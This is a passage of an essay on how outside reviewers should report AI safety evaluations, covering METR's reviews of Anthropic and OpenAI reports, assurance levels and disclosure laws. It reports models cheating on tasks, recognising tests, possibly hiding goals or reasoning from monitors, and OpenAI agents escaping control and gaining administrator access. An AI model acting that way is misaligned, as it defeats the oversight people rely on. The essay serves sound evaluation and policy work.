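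The worry about published reports is more reasonable. Nobody can take back a published secret, and a developer's engineers usually know better than an outsider which detail a rival is missing. Reuters notes that technology companies typically forbid the firms they work with to share such information without consent. These companies are also seeking trillion-dollar valuations and may soon sell shares to the public, so leaks and bad news would both cost them more, which increases the temptation to call bad news a trade secret.

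The reviewers' best reply is that the trade secret may itself be the evidence of risk. Suppose a developer finds a way to train models to reason in strings of numbers instead of words. The new models are cheaper to run, so competitors would want the method, but no monitor that relies on reading a model's reasoning works on them. The developer could honestly call the method a trade secret, yet someone judging whether the company can supervise its models needs to know about it.

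The reviewer can usually publish the consequence without the method. For example, the reviewer could write, "Monitors that read this model's reasoning no longer work." This gives competitors a hint, but they would still have to work out how to train such a model. Occasionally the hint alone is valuable, because competitors who learn that an approach works can decide where to spend their money. The public's interest then conflicts with the developer's. The developer is a poor judge of that conflict, and the reviewer isn't ideal either, because the reviewer loses nothing if the secret gets out. An outside arbiter with the right expertise and no stake in the company would be better.

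Without one, the fairest rule is probably to let developers remove details on stated grounds but never the reviewer's conclusion. The reviewer should always be free to say that evidence is missing and whether it raises or lowers their concern. A statement like "The removed evidence makes us more worried" reveals very little about a training method. Apollo's terms come fairly close to this rule, and Transluce's would too if they didn't exclude internal models.

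Mother Jones criticizes OpenAI's pilots, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired say the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things, according to thezvi. These criticisms have merit, but they apply more to what assessors can see than to what they can publish. If OpenAI redacts a transcript that Apollo has read, Apollo can tell readers that something is missing and why it matters, but it may not know that a transcript exists if OpenAI never shows it.

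## How should the conclusion be worded?

A good conclusion is specific enough that evidence could support it or show it to be wrong. "The model is safe" leaves out which model, which danger and how anyone checked, so no evidence could really support it, and almost nothing that happened later would clearly refute it.

### The parts of a bounded claim

Suppose the biologist in the virus example gives the model six new tasks. In each, the model must write a plan for a step where amateurs usually get stuck, detailed enough that a virologist would expect it to work in a real laboratory. The model tries each task ten times and fails all 60 attempts. A bounded claim about this result has ten parts.

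| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| System and version | The March checkpoint, in its helpful-only version, with filters off and web search on |
| Date | Tests from 9 to 13 March |
| Question tested | Can the model write a plan for these steps that would work in a laboratory? |
| Access | Queries and the model's visible reasoning, but no training data and no chance to train it further |
| Method | Six confidential tasks, ten fresh attempts at each, and two virologists marking every plan |
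| Result, with uncertainty | No successes in 60 attempts, so the success rate on these tasks is probably below about 5% |
| Assumptions | The developer supplied the right checkpoint, and the model was trying |
| What the reviewer withheld | The tasks, the plans and the marking guide |
| What the reviewer didn't check | The released product, other steps, and people working with the model for weeks |
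| What would make the claim lapse | Further training, new tools, or a better prompt that gets a working plan |

A phrase like "some information was not available" could mean that the reviewer withheld something or that the reviewer didn't check something. The biologist has read the withheld plans and can vouch for them, but nobody has checked how the model performs on other steps.

Reviewers are probably most likely to forget the last row, because a claim looks finished on the day they write it. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to include explicit assumptions and validity conditions, and to expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true. For example, The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings "very low" in February 2026, but "low" by August. Anyone who quoted the February wording in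 September was using an outdated estimate.

Developers can name such conditions in advance. In its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed the facts that had to stay true for its conclusion to cover later models. METR wanted Anthropic to add the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, since another company might guard against sabotage less carefully. Anthropic had included it in its 2025 pilot report. It is a good condition because outsiders have a decent chance of noticing when it stops being true.

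### Sixty failures

A model that fails all 60 attempts at a task may still have a success rate above zero. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the model fails all 60 with probability (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This is about 0.2% when *p* is 10% and about 55% when *p* is 1%, so the result is strong evidence against a 10% success rate but is consistent with 1%.

The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which 60 failures in a row would have a probability of exactly 5%:

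(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

That is about 5%. A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of attempts. To get the bound down to 1%, the biologist would need about 300 failures in a row. (This is a one-sided bound. A two-sided 95% interval would run from zero to about 6%, so the report should state which one it uses.)

Although the tasks are secret, any reader can do the arithmetic to check that 60 failures support a bound of 5% but not one of 1%.

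The bound covers the model's average success rate on those six tasks, and the model might do much better on a seventh. Suppose it could always do 39% of tasks of this kind and never do the rest. If the biologist had picked six at random, there would still be about a 5% chance that the model could do none of them. So although the 60 failures limit the success rate on these six tasks to 5%, the model might still be able to do more than a third of similar tasks. One attempt at each of 60 different tasks would have supported a much broader claim, though the biologist would have had to write 54 more tasks.

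The bound also applies only to that set-up, and no formula can extend it to cover what a better prompt or a patient human helper would have added. Marking errors also affect the bound. If the virologists overlook one working plan in five, it rises from about 5% to about 6%.

Even a 5% success rate may not reassure anybody. At that rate, a person who tried 60 times would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one working plan. An amateur might not recognise it among the bad ones, but a trained biologist probably would. The Canadian AI Safety Institute therefore asks evaluators to make clear whether a result describes a single attempt or hundreds of attempts that reword the same request.

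With all this in hand, the biologist can replace "the model is safe" with something like this:

"From 9 to 13 March, the March version of the model, with its safeguards off, failed all 60 attempts at six confidential tasks about growing a virus. Its average success rate on those tasks in that set-up is probably below about 5%. This assumes that the developer gave us the right model and that the model performed as well as it could. We have withheld the tasks and the answers because they are hazardous. We did not test other tasks, the released product, or what a determined person could get from the model over several weeks. The result no longer applies if the developer trains the model further or gives it new tools."

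A journalist will quote at most one sentence of this conclusion, so the opening sentence needs to make sense on its own. It does, because it gives the version, the number of attempts and the subject. The conclusion doesn't use the word "safe" because safety also depends on who can use the model and what else they need to make a virus, and the biologist tested neither.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

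Real reviews rarely produce a single number. Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published reviews of three of Anthropic's arguments about risk. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. A March 2026 review covers the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, and a May review covers Anthropic's argument that this model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In each review, METR rated the main claims on whether Anthropic gave enough information, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed.

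| | Pilot sabotage report | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Automated R&D section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-public material METR saw | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist, interviews with staff | Unredacted report with five passages the public can't read, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal review, the questions from a staff survey, some monitoring results, material from the March review |
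| Verdict on the risk | Agreed that it was low | Agreed that it was very low but not negligible | Agreed that it was very low |
| Verdict on the argument | Mostly adequate | Several weak supporting claims | Inadequate to establish the conclusion |
| What changed by the updated version | From 6 significant and 17 minor issues to 3 and 9, including some new ones | METR dropped 2 significant and 6 minor issues | METR dropped 1 significant and 1 minor issue |

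In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so monitors that read the reasoning would detect bad intentions. METR mostly agreed, but thought some bad behaviour might not need written reasoning. Training could teach a model to habitually keep quiet about its aims or recognise a test. METR considered this unlikely for such a limited model.

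METR had also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't punished the model for writing down bad intentions. Such punishment could teach a model to keep the intentions but stop writing them down. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR couldn't publish the answers to its checklist, but it published the whole list of assumptions, so readers can at least see what the conclusion depends on. More reviewers should do this, because it places almost no burden on the developer.

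The pilot review's wording is slightly inconsistent. METR's summary calls the catastrophic sabotage risk "low", while a later passage calls the risk from internal use of Opus 4 "very low". The difference hardly mattered in October 2025, but in August 2026 Anthropic reported a change from "very low" to "low" as an increase in risk. Reviewers should define such terms or use only one of them.

By March 2026, METR had stronger reservations. It thought Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, which would make good behaviour in them much less informative. It rated itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. While measuring what the models could do, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. METR added that it had used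 different infrastructure and methods of detecting cheating for the two, so the comparison is rough. Saying that Opus 4.6 "cheats four times as often" would leave out that caveat.

The March review also shows how to write about evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much more willing than earlier models to help with AI safety research. METR objected that this meant little unless someone found out why. Anthropic then explained the cause privately, and METR withdrew the objection but left it in the text, labeled "Issue resolved by private correspondence". Readers don't learn the explanation, but they know there was a problem and that confidential evidence resolved it. METR also disclosed a gap it had learned about privately. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power, but the scan had failed to run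 on 4% of them. Anthropic staff then checked those environments by hand, which METR found mostly reassuring.

METR also disclosed Anthropic's influence over the text of its 2026 reviews. Anthropic had a general right to veto both reviews but didn't use it. METR hopes to limit such rights to redactions in future. METR reworded one minor point in the March review to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differs from Opus 4.5, and changed nothing in the May review.

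### The survey of 16 employees

The argument that METR found inadequate in May rested mainly on a survey. Anthropic had asked 16 of its staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined".

The survey can't support the words "very low", because the most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 respondents could have thought the chance was 40%, and the result would have been the same. METR recommended adding an option such as less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

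The word "none" was also wrong. Five of the 16 participants had at first answered differently: three had said such a replacement was likely, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. In March, METR wrote that all five then changed their answers. In May, with more material, it reported that one of them had never directly answered the question. It would be accurate to write that 15 participants thought the chance was below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and that one didn't directly answer. This wording supports a much weaker conclusion than "none" does.

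Anthropic had also named the survey after the danger level it was meant to rule out, and said at the top that it was one of the main inputs to that decision. METR thought this could nudge employees towards reassuring answers. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied largely on its own measurements of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. If METR had had only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed. Evidence from public use exists only after a model is released, so the lack of such reports by May can reassure people but couldn't have justified a release in February. METR made a similar admission in March about the weeks since the launch.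 A reviewer who relies on such evidence should say so, as METR did, or readers may think the developer had good grounds at the time.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result and add the word "modest", so it dropped both complaints from its updated review. The updated review reports no problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence, while the original reported a significant one. Each review is accurate about the version of the text it covers. METR (2026) tells readers to go by the original, which covers the section as Anthropic first sent it, and METR (2026) gives the same advice about the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. This is the right choice, because a reader who sees only the updated review can't tell how careful the developer was before the outside review.

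### A narrow review

In October and November 2026, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, and each title names the section and the month. This helps because people often repeat only the title. An older METR review, of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, is an even better example of a narrow conclusion. Before releasing the model, OpenAI retrained it the way a criminal might, to see how dangerous it could become.

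METR reviewed only the method of these experiments. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that were about better testing, relevant to catastrophic risk, and feasible within 14 business days. An earlier version of its guidelines had also allowed recommendations about safeguards. At first, METR saw an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the retraining data, and transcripts from a different model, o4-mini, after similar retraining.

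METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI announced that it had incorporated nine of the 17. METR counted eight as implemented and one urgent recommendation as partly addressed. In that recommendation, METR had asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached the "High" level of danger. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them.

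METR then said that it had made no overall assessment of what the model could do and took no position on whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also hadn't considered attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that extensively retrained the model and published the result. In a note above the review, METR said that a non-disclosure agreement had required it to submit the text to OpenAI for approval. It added in a footnote that OpenAI had asked it to remove one reference to an earlier draft of the paper.

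METR found, roughly, that OpenAI's experiments had six urgent weaknesses and that OpenAI fixed five of them and part of the sixth. Readers could not honestly take this to mean that METR had declared gpt-oss safe.

Narrow reviews can miss important questions, though. OpenAI set the limits here, and a 14-day rule excludes any experiment that takes a month, however important. A developer could commission a dozen narrow, accurate reviews without anyone examining the question that worries people most. A reviewer can't prevent this alone, but it can say who set the limits, as METR did.

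### Checking an argument and assessing a risk

In all four of these reviews, METR examined the developer's own work. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) calls this confirmation, which can include repeating the developer's tests, reviewing its methods, or reviewing the assessment as a whole. In an independent assessment, the reviewer instead decides what could go wrong, chooses the tests, and builds a separate case that the danger does or does not exist.

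For the biologist, that would mean asking what an amateur would need to make a virus, then finding out how much of it the model can supply, including things the developer never thought to test.

Checking a developer's argument and assessing the risk can lead to different conclusions. The developer may be right even though its argument is weak, which is roughly what METR found in May. It may also argue well about every danger it lists but omit another. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research. METR replied that AI could speed up research enormously before that point, for example by doing all the engineering and running and analysing all the experiments while people chose only the direction. METR noticed this omission because it knows AI research well. It didn't review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, saying it lacked the expertise, and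 it might easily have missed a similar omission there.

A reviewer should therefore give separate verdicts on the conclusion and on the developer's argument for it, and name the evidence behind each. For example, the reviewer could write, "We agree with the conclusion, but the developer's argument doesn't establish it." This is awkward, and a headline writer will keep only half of it, but the simpler wordings would mislead. "We agree with the developer" would hide the developer's poor reasons, and "we disagree with the developer's report" would make people think the model was dangerous.

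Outsiders can also assess a claim using only public evidence, provided they say so. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that this model can't replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers agreed that the claim was probably true "based on the public evidence provided". They objected that only three experts had given feedback on chemical weapons, and that on one automated test the human participants may have had two to ten times the model's resources. They also wanted an outsider to check the non-public data, as SecureBio had done for a recent risk report. The reviewers' agreement deserves some weight, but less than that of a reviewer who had seen the non-public data.

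The choice of verb can also mislead readers. People who hear that METR "worked with" a company on a model may assume that it audited the company. METR had to correct this impression early on, explaining in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it hadn't intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. "Read", "tested", "reran" and "interviewed" are better verbs than "audited" or "verified" because readers can picture what the reviewer did.

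### How sure the reviewer is

Accountants, who have worked on this problem for much longer, distinguish two levels of confidence. When they audit a company's accounts, they give reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. They test the records themselves and then directly state their opinion that the accounts are fair in all the respects that matter. When they only review the accounts, they mostly ask questions and check whether the figures look plausible. They then give limited assurance, which they word negatively by saying that nothing came to their attention that made them think the accounts were wrong.

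"Nothing came to our attention" is worth only as much as the search behind it. A reviewer who never looked could truthfully write it, yet to an outsider it sounds nearly the same as affirming the claim. AI reviewers constantly use this negative form ("we found no evidence that..."). It is often the most they can honestly say, but they should always add what they examined, for how long, and whether they would have noticed the problem if it existed.

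Brundage and colleagues extend the idea to AI with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An AAL describes how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, whereas the access levels of Charnock and colleagues describe what a reviewer gets from the developer. The table's examples follow those Brundage and colleagues give for each AAL.

| Level | Typical time and access | A conclusion it could support | What could still be wrong |
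|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and a little internal information | Three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out; staff who ignore the written rules; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some view of the model's internals, safety documents, interviews across several teams | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release rules for this launch | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
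| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to the models, and authority to examine anything | The auditors see every major training run, and computing records rule out hidden ones above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company kept to an agreed restriction on training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of yet |

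At the two lower levels, auditors can catch mistakes but will often miss deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Writing in January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year.

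METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports seem to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR read unredacted documents and asked many questions, which is more than AAL-1 requires. But it relied heavily on Anthropic's answers and couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. By the time METR finished, only one employee had done the structured interviews meant to check Anthropic's answers to the pilot checklist.

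An assurance level describes how confident auditors are in their conclusion, and they can be very confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. If the labels catch on, some company will almost certainly advertise its model as "AAL-2 audited" without saying what the auditors concluded. The level should appear in the same sentence as the conclusion so that readers don't mistake the level for a grade.

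### What the AI institutes ask for

Government institutes have begun to agree on what an evaluation report should contain. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what members of the international network of AI institutes agree on. The network's ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. They agree that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, and say so in the report. Evaluators should describe their methods clearly enough for others to repeat the work. They should report each evaluation separately, include estimates of uncertainty, and explain their reasoning when they use a result to support a claim about the real world. The main findings should make sense to non-specialists.

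Reporting each evaluation separately is especially useful when the tests are confidential. A developer that writes "the model performed poorly across our biological evaluations" may be averaging nine failures with one alarming success. A list of all ten results would reveal that success, even if the content of every test were redacted.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* adds detail on automated tests, in which software marks the answers. Evaluators should define precisely what they mean to measure and acknowledge what the definition leaves out, because this limits the claims they can make later. They should also compare the automatic marks with human marks on a sample. If they keep adjusting a prompt to get better answers, they should record every change, the reason for it and its effect. A reader could then tell whether the biologist's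 model failed after one clumsy prompt or after 20 increasingly good ones. But the guidance doesn't cover the interpretation of results, which is the step where evaluators would go from "failed 60 attempts" to "safe".

The Canadian AI Safety Institute goes further on interpretation, asking evaluators to state, at a minimum, the test's purpose and the uses it applies to, the method, the exact model and settings, the limitations and statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. Conflicts of interest aren't among the ten parts of a bounded claim, but they are worth stating alongside them. The institute also asks whether a test can still distinguish good models from better ones, because another score of 98% reveals little if every recent model has scored 98%.

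It recommends different versions for different readers. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments get more of the sensitive detail, and the developer gets everything it needs to fix the problem. This works well as long as every version states the same conclusion. If the evaluator calls a risk "moderate" in the government's version and "limited" in the public's, it has misled the public, even though neither description is false.

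The institutes haven't agreed on how flexible a standard report template should be. A rigid template would make reports easier to compare but might not suit every kind of test. METR staff have helped to write STREAM, a standard for what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations are rigorous. As of METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), STREAM focused on chemical and biological weapons.

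Neither the network's list of agreed points nor the Canadian minimum includes a statement of when a result stops applying. A template could add one as a compulsory line, such as "Valid for the March checkpoint until the developer trains it further or gives it new tools."

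## What must be disclosed by law, and what may be withheld?

The AI institutes' advice is voluntary, and a reviewer's contract binds only those who sign it, but laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union impose duties on developers without their agreement. These laws mostly require developers to publish summaries and give the authorities somewhat more information. They do much less to guarantee outside reviewers access to the evidence.

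### California's SB 53

California's governor approved SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and Digital Policy Alert lists it as in force from 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

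Section 22757.12 requires such a company to publish two kinds of document. The first is a framework, which the company must follow, explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including how it uses third parties. The second is a transparency report, which the company must publish by the time it releases a new model. The report must summarize the company's risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card can serve as this report.

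If the developer in the virus example is large enough to be covered, it has to summarise its virus test and disclose that an outside biologist took part, but section 22757.12 doesn't require it to publish what the biologist concluded. If the biologist thought 30 of the model's answers were dangerous, the developer could write that "an outside expert reviewed our assessment" without mentioning those answers.

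It might still break the law, because subdivision (e) forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. But the subdivision exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer could probably use that exemption if it honestly disagreed with the biologist, but not if it knew the biologist was right.

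Subdivision (f) allows a developer to redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The law's list of grounds for redaction doesn't include embarrassment or the fact that an analysis is unfinished. Anthropic left unfinished analyses out of a public report in 2025, before the law took effect. A redaction must also be necessary, which is a demanding standard. If a harmless paraphrase would protect the public just as well, it's hard to see how the redaction is necessary.

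But the law requires only summaries, and a developer can leave a fact out of a summary without redacting it or justifying the omission. The developer also decides for itself whether the grounds for redaction apply, and no official has to approve its redactions before publication. Under the five-year rule, a later investigator should still be able to find the original.

The public gets much less information about models that a company uses only internally. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, but not if the main purpose is evaluation. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Section 22757.13(f) exempts those summaries from the state's public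 records law, so a journalist can't obtain them through a records request.

The exemption also covers reports of critical safety incidents, which developers must normally file within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 2027, the Office will publish an annual report on these incidents, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so a reader might learn that there were four incidents but not that all four happened at one company.

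The definition of an incident is narrow too. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside tests designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably have to qualify under the fourth category, and whether it does is open to dispute.

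Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under section 22757.15, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, though a court's finding that the company misled the public would harm it more than the fine would.

### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 also added section 1107.1 to California's Labor Code, which bars a developer from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, and from using a contract to prevent the report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information shows such a danger or violation. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

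That strong protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on something else and notices a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on the company's response to their complaint.

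Section 1107.1 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and other covered employees with authority to deal with the problem, but not to outside reviewers. It therefore gives no clear protection to someone like the researcher whom OpenAI fired, by his account, over how he communicated with METR. California could fix this by also protecting disclosures to reviewers whom the developer has already given access under a confidentiality agreement. Telling them about a danger is much less risky for the developer than telling a newspaper.

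### The audit laws of September 2026

California's governor signed two further bills on 9 September 2026. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls one of them, SB 813, a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. The framework is optional for developers. Under section 8898.4 of the chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to undergo an audit to develop or run an AI system.

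SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria, by 1 January 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations". These organisations may take market-rate payment from the company they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. They must report to the agency and the legislature each year on their methods, funding and governance. They may redact the report on the same grounds as in SB 53, and have the same duty to explain redactions. The report doesn't have to include their findings about any particular developer.

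The other bill, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits whether a company's AI controls comply with state law must be on a public register. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor can't have a relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and can't judge its own work. It also can't assign anyone to the audit who worked on the subject of the audit for the company within the past 12 months.

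These rules address several conflicts of interest among today's reviewers. A firm with a joint business group selling the developer's models would have to explain that relationship. But the final text bans auditors from taking a job with the audited company only while they are working on the audit, whereas an earlier version would have extended the ban for 12 months afterwards.

Section 11549.83(d) requires something close to a limitations statement. The audit report must describe anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems or access available. A reader would want to know this, but the auditor has to give the report only to the company, which already knows what it withheld. AB 1405 requires no public version and gives the auditor no right of access. The legislature could easily improve it by requiring the company to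 publish the limitations section whenever it advertises the audit.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds Article 44-B to the state's General Business Law. As amended in 2026, it resembles California's SB 53 in requiring developers to publish a framework and give the state confidential material. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The act also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, whose staff already handle confidential information from banks. It doesn't require developers to hire an outside auditor, so New Yorkers still depend on the developer's summary and whatever the new office chooses to report.

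Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires independent audits from 2028, so developers there can't avoid an unwelcome audit by not commissioning one. But the auditor still has a conflict of interest if the developer picks it, and checking whether a company followed its own framework reveals little about whether the framework was any good. The audits will help the public most if the published part lists the evidence the auditor requested but didn't receive.

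### The European Union

The EU separates what the authority sees from what the public sees more sharply than California does. Its AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation, including test results, available for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It requires them to publish only a summary of the content they used for training. Article 55 also requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

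The Commission can check a developer's claims by demanding documents under Article 91. If those aren't enough, Article 92 allows it to test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to the source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, so the developer has a much stronger reason to cooperate than under SB 53.

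The details are in the Code of Practice, which signatories can use to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, though the act still binds it. Signatories to the safety chapter send the AI Office a Model Report for each model, which contains the risk assessment and the argument for releasing it. Appendix 3.5 also requires tests by qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched properly and found no one suitable. The second exception is reasonable for now because there are few such evaluators, but a developer could abuse it by searching late or offering poor terms.

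The company includes the evaluators' reports in its Model Report as far as confidentiality agreements allow. So if the biologist tested the virus model under the Code, the AI Office would have a fair chance of reading the biologist's own report. The public would get a summary at most. Measure 10.2 calls for the company to publish shortened versions of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information or anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards.

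Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They may request only what is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Developers would hardly hand over their full reports without such a rule. But it also means that an official who reads a Model Report and finds the public summary too favorable can't publish the missing pages. The official can start proceedings or press the developer to correct the summary. EU law also gives people a general right to request the institutions' documents, but developers will surely invoke its exception for commercial interests.

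### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

The United States has no federal law of this kind. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary. It sets no penalty for a company that hires a weak auditor or none, and it gives the public no right to read an auditor's findings.

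The Accord could have some indirect legal force. If a company said it was honouring the Accord when it wasn't, it would be making a statement about how it manages risk, and SB 53 forbids misleading statements on that subject. Signing may therefore expose a company to a legal risk it would have avoided by staying silent, although no court has tested this idea.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would turn some of these promises into legal duties. It would set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, with requirements that depend on the developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it was still with the House Energy and Commerce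 Committee on 17 September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill could be combined with related bills for a floor vote in December.

The bill could also reduce disclosure in California. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a cosponsor, says the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". One national audit rule would probably be better than three different state rules. But if Congress displaced SB 53 and adopted looser grounds for redaction, readers in California would lose the explanations they now get.

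### How secrets come out anyway

A developer can comply with every publication rule and still lose control of its confidential material, because regulators can demand it and what they learn can end up in a lawsuit. California's case against OpenAI is an example.

*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from Pennsylvania's attorney general, describes a coalition of 15 states that questioned the company after the Hugging Face break-in. A company can answer such a demand vaguely, but a subpoena is a legal order. The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served one on OpenAI in October 2026, and OpenAI said it would provide information about the incident and its response.

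On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state accuses the company of unfair and deceptive business practices and of creating a public nuisance. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

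IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure to the state that agents had got out of its control more than 80 times in testing. The complaint also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI had no veto over the complaint, whether or not it would have published the count itself.

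Readers should be as careful with the complaint as with a developer's press release, because it too is a public conclusion drawn partly from evidence they can't see, and California wants to win. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that these were cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed attacks. Someone who read only Bonta's statement could imagine 80 cyberattacks on other companies, but some of the incidents may have been trivial, and readers can't tell how many from the total.

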